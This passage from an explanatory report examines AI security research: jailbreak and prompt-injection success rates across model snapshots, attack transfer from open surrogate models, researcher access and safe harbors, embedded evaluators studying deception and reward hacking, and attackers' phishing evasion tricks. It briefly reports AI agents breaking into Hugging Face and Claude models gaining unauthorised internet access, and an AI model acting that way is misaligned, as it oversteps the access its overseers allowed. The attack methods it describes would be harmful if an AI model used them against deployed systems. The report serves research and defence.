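By the same calculation, the two GPT-4 snapshots differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.3, and the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots differ by even less, so chance could account for those differences. The fall from 1.01% to 0.10% in GPT-4o is probably real, but it is a drop from about ten successes to one. Evertz and colleagues describe the smaller differences as "still notable", which somewhat overstates them. Their results show that a change of snapshot can more than triple an attack success rate but often makes little difference.

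These are also old models that few companies would choose now. There is less evidence on newer models, but it supports the same conclusion. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran two families of jailbreak attacks against three recent Claude models. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, its successor. With simple persuasion in a single message, the rates were 0.42% and 7.63%. Anthropic gave these models different names, but if a paper wrote only "Claude Fable", readers could not tell which model it had tested, and the overall success rates differ by a factor of three.

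Whether two success rates are comparable depends on how replies were scored as well as which model version was tested. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested requests in languages for which models have little training data. The attacks appeared to succeed 96.0% of the time when the researchers scored replies by matching keywords, but 2.7% when another language model judged them. The snapshot effect looks modest by comparison. The secret-key test avoids this scoring problem because it only checks whether the key appears in the reply.

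### Compressed copies and changing services

Open models have versions too, and many of the differences come from quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 16-bit weight might be stored in 4 bits, for example. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on three small Llama models, using quantized copies from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke.

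The effect of compression varied by model and supplier. Ollama's 2-bit copy of CodeLlama revealed the key in 69.5% of attempts, compared with 18.2% for the uncompressed model, so heavy compression seemed to remove much of its resistance. Llama 2's rate fell from 6.1% uncompressed to 1.6% at 2 bits. At 4 bits, the rate was 15.5% for Ollama's copy of CodeLlama and 58.2% for TheBloke's. A researcher who reported "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" would have given more detail than most but still omitted the supplier.

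A company that rents an open model from a hosting service may not know which version it gets. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven hosts and found that only one, Together AI, stated the precision of each model. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored nine developers on what they disclose about changes to their models after release. All nine offered identifiers with dates or version numbers. Five documented a way to stay on one fixed snapshot, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven developers that also ran a consumer chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

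None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the developer's published safety tests. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't explain how these names correspond. Even with an exact identifier, outsiders have to trust the developer that nothing has changed, and the identifier may not cover the filters around the model. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so the totals for individual developers are less reliable than the finding about all nine.

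### Retired models

Even careful researchers lose access to a snapshot when the developer eventually withdraws it. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI had shut down older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. According to OpenAI's schedule, it had withdrawn eight of the ten snapshots in the secret-key experiment by that date, less than a year after *Chasing Shadows* came out, and the other two will end in January 2027. Anyone who doubts the GPT-3.5 result can recalculate the sampling error but can't easily repeat the test.

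Nobody seems to have counted how often AI security papers study models that are already retired or soon will be. In medicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy et al., 2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. About 42% of the mentions were of a model that the developer had retired by publication or would retire within two years. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Security conferences may publish faster than medical journals, but the same companies decide when to retire the models their papers study.

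Experiments on open models can also be hard to repeat when the models are run through a hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) returned to its hosting service after a month and found that the service had withdrawn four of the paper's eight models. One was a version of Google's Gemma, which anyone can still download and run elsewhere, though perhaps not at the same precision.

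Products also have to change models, often in a hurry. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, traced changes in public code on GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. He estimated that application developers made 82% of their replacements after the shutdown date. Some of those applications were probably idle, since only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to something in use. Most developers chose another model from the same company, and only 11% of the changes added anything like a test. Public repositories may not reflect how an insurer builds its software, but a company that replaces its model without testing doesn't know whether a defence it tuned for the old one still works.

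### Leaked test data

Leakage matters most for tools that companies would run on private material. A model that has memorised known vulnerabilities in public code may do well on a benchmark but badly on a bank's own software. PIGuard scored much higher on the benchmark its developers had trained it on, which suggests that the effect can be large for prompt-injection detectors too.

Evertz and colleagues tested the effect of leakage by training a small code model to recognise vulnerable functions in three public datasets, then training further copies with 20% to 100% of the test set mixed into the training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerabilities caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score rose almost linearly as they leaked more.

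That is a large gain for a model that has learned nothing useful, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary leakage. The model was trained on the leaked examples ten times, with their correct labels, whereas a commercial model might have been trained on the same function once, among billions of web pages, with no label marking it as vulnerable.

In the next experiment, the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first half of 100 functions from one of the datasets, PrimeVul, and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 commit messages, the notes that programmers write to describe a change. Surprisingly, none of the models completed any of them correctly, even by a loose standard for a match. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 full messages, in case its safety training was keeping it from reproducing memorized text, but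 it still completed none correctly.

Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a model can benefit from data that it can't recite. Still, PrimeVul was a good candidate for leakage because it comes from well-known public projects, and the test showed no sign of any. The 65.2% therefore can't be read as the share of papers with inflated scores, because for many of those papers nobody knows whether the scores are inflated.

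Researchers can reduce doubt about whether a model saw the test data in training by using material that appeared after its training ended, or by comparing its scores on older and newer examples. More simply, the insurer can test on its own claim letters, which have never been online and so are less likely than public benchmarks to be in the training data.

### From small open models to large closed ones

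Some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and reused the successful ones on closed models. They worked 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.0% and 2.7% for an older method under the same conditions. This is good evidence against dismissing all research on surrogate models, although neither target was its developer's most capable model.

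*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) had much less success with larger targets. The attack used an altered image that the researchers had designed on a 7-billion-parameter open model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of the test requests without the attack and 26% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20% under the attack. The researchers attribute the weak results to the difference in size between the models, and they lacked the computing power to design the image on a larger one.

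Model size alone can't explain how well attacks transfer. *JailBound* (2026) transferred attacks from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found average success rates of 50% on Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model, 24% on one about ten times as large, and 57% on a larger Qwen model. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the most resistant, and Gemini models fell in between. A surrogate from the same family as the target may be more informative, but outsiders usually can't get one for Claude or GPT.

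*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but those developed on weaker models didn't necessarily work on stronger ones. Researchers who can use only one surrogate should therefore pick the largest they can run.

A failed transfer is weak evidence that the closed model is safe, because an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt against the real service. In CAISI's experiment, for example, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted ready-made attacks far better than attacks that testers had designed for it. A defence that works on a surrogate may also fail on the closed model. If a filter protects a small Llama model, the insurer still has to test whether it protects Claude, however carefully the researchers report their surrogate results.

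### What would help

Exact reporting is the easiest remedy. Evertz and colleagues ask researchers to report the model's full identifier, the date, and whether they used the API or the chatbot. For open models, they also want the precise file version and the quantization level. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the identifier, much as they expect clinical papers to give a drug's lot number. This would let the insurer see that a paper tested a different snapshot from its own, but it wouldn't bring back a retired model or reveal a change in a filter.

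Archives could keep retired models available. Kim notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, but this doesn't help researchers who can't run them. OpenAI says customers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a university may not be able to afford it. Companies have understandable reasons to switch old models off, since the models occupy hardware and may have known weaknesses. Limiting access to people checking published results would avoid most of the danger, but the company would have to permit their tests.

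The technical side is easier for open models. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. Researchers can record the hash and later confirm that they are using an identical copy. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company.

A sensible experiment would use an open-weight model as a permanent reference, since results on it are easier to repeat. It would also include several closed models, which are more relevant to most customers, to see how far the finding extends. Testing too few models can give a misleading result. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, so a paper that tested only those three would have concluded that jailbreaks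 no longer work.

The company can also watch for changes itself. *RADE* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of requests and comparing what the system does with them before and after each update:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome].

If the insurer replays 500 old claims and 15 of them change from "pay" to "refer to a person" or the reverse, D is 3%, and its staff can read the 15 files. If none changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 120 documents a day at the insurer's volume. D also doesn't count changes in the payment amount, such as a draft for $9,000 instead of $900 on a claim the model still approves, so the insurer would have to check amounts separately.

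### When the update is the fix

Developers can reasonably answer complaints about silent updates by saying that an update may be the protection researchers asked for. If a university reports an attack and the developer blocks it the next day, the published attack no longer works because the developer acted on the report. Announcing a fix in advance could also give attackers time to use the flaw. Newer models tend to be harder to break. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer generation.

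But customers can't assume that a change is an improvement. The later GPT-3.5 snapshot leaked its key more than three times as often as the earlier one, and Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. Business Standard's *OpenAI to discontinue GPT-5, GPT-4o and other models today* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it had become sycophantic. Those users noticed the change in the model's manner, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a weaker defence against hidden instructions in a repair estimate.

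A developer could announce the date it changed a filter without explaining which attack the filter stops. Researchers whose attack had stopped working could then check whether it failed before or after the change. Without the date, an attack that the developer has blocked looks the same as one that never worked.

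## Access rules for outside researchers

Researchers could check whether an attack was blocked or never worked by switching off the developer's filters and trying again. With a closed model, they need the developer's permission to do this, or to examine almost anything else behind the public service. Developers give some outsiders much more access than others, and that access largely determines what they can find out.

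### What each level of access reveals

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the chatbot or API that customers use. Researchers at this level test the real product, so they can see whether an attack works and how often, but they usually can't tell why one fails. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter may have caught the request, the model may have declined it, or the user interface may have cut the reply short.

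The reason matters to the insurer. Suppose that without any filters the model would obey a share m of doctored estimates, and that the filters stop a share b of those. Then

observed attack success rate = m(1 − b).

A researcher who has only the public interface can't tell from a 4% rate how much the filters are stopping. The model might obey 40% of the estimates while the filters stop 90% of those, or it might obey 4% while the filters stop none. A fraudster who gets around the filters will succeed ten times as often in the first case and no more often in the second.

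At the next level, the developer removes safeguards. Switching off the filters gives m directly. Some evaluators also receive a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests, to measure what an attacker could do if every refusal failed.

Internal versions of a model let researchers study how a weakness develops. Developers save copies called checkpoints during training, and comparing them could show which stage made a model more willing to obey planted instructions. Some risks also arise before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like those behind the incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

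With the weights, researchers can inspect the model's internal calculations and work out which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, so they no longer need a surrogate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this white-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Researchers with black-box access see only the outputs. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which are more precise than estimates from a limited sample of replies.

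With access to training data, researchers could settle many arguments about leakage by searching it for their test material. They might also find text that an attacker had planted. But according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI did not name even the five largest public datasets it used.

Usage and incident records show what happens after release. The insurer needs them to estimate p, the false-alarm formula's term for the share of documents that are malicious. Benchmarks can't supply p because their designers choose how many attacks to include. A developer's logs could at least show how often attacks occur across its customers.

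Some incidents can be found only in a company's logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its logs for tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. An outsider with the weights of those models could have shown that they were capable of such behaviour, but not that it had happened.

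Time and technical information matter as well. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who propose three standard levels of access to a model and information about it. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model but get very little other information. At the highest, they get access to its internals and comprehensive documentation. Naming the level in a safety report would help readers, since "external experts tested the model" could describe either.

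### Account suspensions and safe harbors

Researchers can lose access even to the public interface. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Terms of service for popular systems prohibited jailbreaking and other standard methods of AI security research, and a developer could close an account without giving a reason. Only Google and Inflection offered users any justification for enforcement, and they found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

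Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described one case in which an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

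This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were. The researchers note that it leaves out people who never started such work for fear of the consequences, and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The deterrent could therefore have been stronger or weaker than their examples suggest.

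Fear of suspension may help explain why researchers rely so heavily on surrogate models. A researcher who runs a copy of Llama on a university computer has no account for a company to suspend. Longpre and colleagues also describe an incentive to choose milder tests, such as attacks on text instead of on images or on a model's use of tools. The insurer is worried about attacks on tool use because its assistant drafts payments.

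Software companies already had a partial solution called a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Several AI developers had safe harbors in 2024, but most covered only traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers about to publish an embarrassing result.

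Longpre and colleagues proposed two broader commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would waive the relevant parts of its terms and treat the research as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to computers. It would also give up claims under the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Under the technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

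In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems covered, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly, usually keeping the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. This isn't a serious problem for lawsuits, because a court can examine afterwards whether the person followed the rules, and someone who stole data would have no protection. Account suspensions are harder, because a developer's monitoring system has to react to a stranger trying to extract dangerous instructions before anyone knows the motive. Longpre and colleagues suggest either letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, with access keys that can be traced to the institution, or reviewing suspensions quickly afterwards. The University of Michigan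 has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

A company's safe harbor can't stop a prosecutor from charging a researcher. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy didn't clearly extend to other research on model behavior. Someone who tests whether an image generator produces illegal pictures might commit a crime if it does.

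By March 2024, OpenAI and Cohere had gone somewhat further than the other developers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. The exact scope of both policies remained unclear. For example, a test of whether a planted email can hijack an agent could count as model safety research, ordinary security research, or an attack on a third party's software.

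More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), some of the same researchers wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That conclusion rests on the original review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about any later changes. Companies can rewrite these policies at any time, so a research group should read the current wording, including the exclusions, before it begins.

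Researcher access programmes are an alternative in which a company approves particular projects and may provide free credits or deeper access. These programmes can save a university a lot of money. But Longpre and colleagues report that applicants often heard nothing after a rejection, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. They acknowledge that a backlog of applications may explain some of this. A programme that selects projects also can't replace a safe harbor, because the company may be less willing to approve projects that would embarrass it.

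### Government testers

Some outsiders test models before release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It also reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that testers of its o3 model, including US and UK government institutes, received early checkpoints and candidates for the final version.

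Such work can be very valuable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government centre that extended AgentDojo, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. But when the team combined them with an agent hijacking attack, it could take control of the agent's computer in about half of its attempts. A group that studied only the language model would probably have missed this attack.

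In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost some of its pre-release access to AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access at that point. Later that month, unnamed sources told Politico that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them.

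The loss was partial, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A British newspaper reported in October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, but neither the administration nor the two companies immediately confirmed this.

The dispute matters for universities even though AISI is a government body. AISI had specialist staff and long-standing agreements, yet it could still lose access within weeks for reasons that seem to have had little to do with its work. A university that planned a three-year project around unreleased models would take the same risk with much less influence.

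### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access to a developer's internal models, systems and staff. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners at the largest banks.

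Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has reached it.

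OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI safety.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
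|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrowly defined review | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved employees | Two reports, with redactions |
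| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models, tests, results and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

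METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. OpenAI also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitoring systems, but the two organisations had not settled the scope.

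Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed, and the blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

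Apollo Research has disclosed these limits. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls its right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. This is a sensible priority because readers can make some allowance for missing evidence if they know it is missing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors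 can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics seem right about the promise. An employee can take an unexpected question to whoever is likely to know the answer, while Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone OpenAI hasn't approved. But the agreements still give outsiders checkpoints and training records that university researchers almost never see.

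### Do universities benefit?

University researchers may benefit indirectly from a published report, which could show them which failures occur inside companies and help them build more realistic tests. Evaluators might also discover that a common research method doesn't work on current models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds an unintended way to score well). Academics design tests for the same behaviours and could learn from any flaws they find in OpenAI's tests.

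For most AI security research, though, the benefit is likely to be small. The insurer wants to know whether a document from an outsider can hijack its assistant, while the OpenAI agreements mainly concern whether a model might act against its developers on its own. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is much closer to the insurer's problem. Anthropic has also announced plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on adversarial testing and other subjects.

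Other researchers can't repeat the embedded evaluators' experiments. A university group that doubts Apollo's conclusion can't obtain the same checkpoint, run the same test or see the evidence that OpenAI removed.

The work also takes a lot of staff time. Apollo's six staff for four months amount to two person-years, which would be hard for a small university group to spare. Too little time weakens the results even when access is good. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI over a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

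Universities would gain more if embedded evaluators could run experiments for them. A research group could send its attack or detector to the evaluators, who would test it on an internal model and return the results. None of the announced agreements appears to provide for this.

### Are the evaluators independent?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on its goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. METR needs that access for its work, and each company can decide whether to invite it back. This dependence gives any evaluator a reason to avoid quarrels over minor points, though it doesn't mean that METR softens its findings.

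Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, which makes it resemble a contractor. According to thezvi, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may be excellent and make OpenAI's models safer, but readers shouldn't treat it as an audit.

Publication rights probably matter more than payment. If a company has to approve each report, it could release the reassuring ones and hold back the rest, and the public would have no way of knowing. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this to SecureBio, which has already published a review of an earlier risk report. But Anthropic lists freedom to publish among four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access, and its first tier doesn't meet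 the publication condition. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current review.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger because METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. For an earlier report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report. They tried to mark each point where this private evidence had influenced a conclusion.

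Some of the critics have disputes with OpenAI. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued the company. Three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed also criticised the agreements, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. These critics may have mixed motives, but readers can check the main complaints against the published terms.

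### Reasons for restriction

Developers have good reasons to limit what outside researchers can access. A model without safeguards could help someone plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who learned how a filter works could leak a way around it. Someone who tests models at several companies might accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

Outside testing can cause harm. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which a misconfigured environment gave a model access to the internet. The model appeared to exploit a basic vulnerability in a real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular paused the evaluations and found no impact beyond that site's data. A developer can reasonably ask a university how it will contain its tests, since even a specialist firm can make this mistake.

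Trade secrets are also a real concern. Even partial access can reveal more than a developer intended, since researchers have used the probabilities a model returns to work out details of its size and design. Anthropic treats information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Some of this information is relevant to safety, so a company may have an honest commercial reason to remove a passage that readers need.

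Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing usage records. An insurer's claim files contain medical histories and bank details, and the insurer would strongly object if its AI supplier let a university read them. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data.

These reasons support restricting access to weights, unsafeguarded models and raw logs, but they offer much less support for suspending a researcher who reports a jailbreak of the public chatbot. Criminals can attempt the same jailbreak regardless of the terms of service, so a strict ban mainly discourages people who obey it. Under a safe harbor for public products, developers would need to put some effort into sorting researchers from attackers, but they wouldn't have to reveal any secrets.

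Developers could support deeper research by granting tiered access and providing secure research environments. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box methods without receiving the weights. Developers can also issue temporary accounts, record every operation, limit each evaluator's access to what the project requires, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room. Charnock and colleagues conclude, largely from practice in other industries, that such measures can probably manage the risks, but stolen model weights would be easier to copy than most industrial secrets.

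Secure environments could also let researchers study usage records. A university could submit a program that counts confirmed prompt injections among the documents an AI service handled in a month. The developer would run it on the logs and release only totals, withholding any so small that they might identify a customer. A total of 300 in 10 million documents would give the insurer a first estimate of p, 0.003%. That estimate could be far off for insurance claims, where the sender stands to gain money, and it would exclude attacks that nobody had noticed.

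Secure enclaves are protected computing environments in which people can analyse data without being able to copy it. They could reduce the need to trust researchers. Charnock and colleagues caution that current systems handle very large computations poorly and require all parties to be online at the same time. The university would also have to trust that the developer had supplied complete logs. An embedded evaluator with access to the original records would be well placed to check this.

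## Surveys of practitioners and counts of what researchers study

Even with excellent access to an insurer's model, researchers could spend years on attacks the insurer will never face. A fraudster who can get money by forging a repair bill has little reason to learn machine learning. To find out whether academics study the right threats, researchers have examined attacks on real systems, surveyed people who build those systems, and counted conference papers by topic.

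*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) states that it is unclear how the field's standard threat model applies to deployed systems. The best-known criticism is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from two universities and three companies.

### What computing a gradient means

A gradient tells an attacker how a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output. Suppose a detector looks at a screenshot of a web page, x, and returns a score s(x) for how likely the page is to be fraudulent. The gradient ∇s(x) lists the slope of that score for every pixel value. To lower the score, the attacker nudges each value in the direction that reduces it:

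x′ = x − ε sign(∇s(x)),

where ε is small enough that people won't notice the change. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate every slope at once. Someone without them could change one value at a time and watch the score, but even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. There are quicker ways to estimate the slopes, and an attacker can also calculate them on a surrogate model and hope that the altered image fools the real one. Or the attacker can make random changes and keep whichever works best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's file classifier, points out.

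### Three cases from industry

Academic papers on evading a spam filter typically assume that one model reads each post and immediately shows the sender its decision. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a different system at Facebook, where a post must pass four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity, such as an account that acts much faster than normal users. Only the last layer examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

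This makes many published attacks harder to carry out. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts will look automated and may never reach the content model. Blocked spammers don't know which layer stopped them, and Facebook may respond to identical posts in different ways, such as by banning one account and making another solve a puzzle. But the case study gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops, and one of its authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so it is better evidence of how the system is designed than of how well it works.

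To see what real attackers do, the group examined a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) from screenshots. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated frequently targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to confuse a model. The pages they discarded were just unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

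Attackers used simple tricks on the 100 suspicious pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some pages had misspelled words such as "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades against software that reads text in images, and none requires computing a gradient. The group also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

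Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how a page was made, because one made with a gradient may look much like one made by guesswork. A bigger problem is that their sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A highly successful attack page would be classified as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would see it. The study is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated tricks, though it is good evidence that simple ones work.

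A 2021 contest gives some idea of how much effort attacks take. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors missed them, without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score but not the model behind it. Four teams had perfect results. The winners sent 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team sent 9,982.

Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses. By that measure, the winners were about 30 times as efficient as the fourth-placed team, but a criminal might care more about time and effort. The fourth team had automated its attack and probably put in little human effort. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries, 288 more than the two winners, but finished on day 12, while the winners finished on day 42. The winners had deliberately waited to see how other teams did, so 42 days overstates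 their work. Even so, someone who wanted to steal passwords quickly would accept the extra queries to finish a month earlier.

### What practitioners reported

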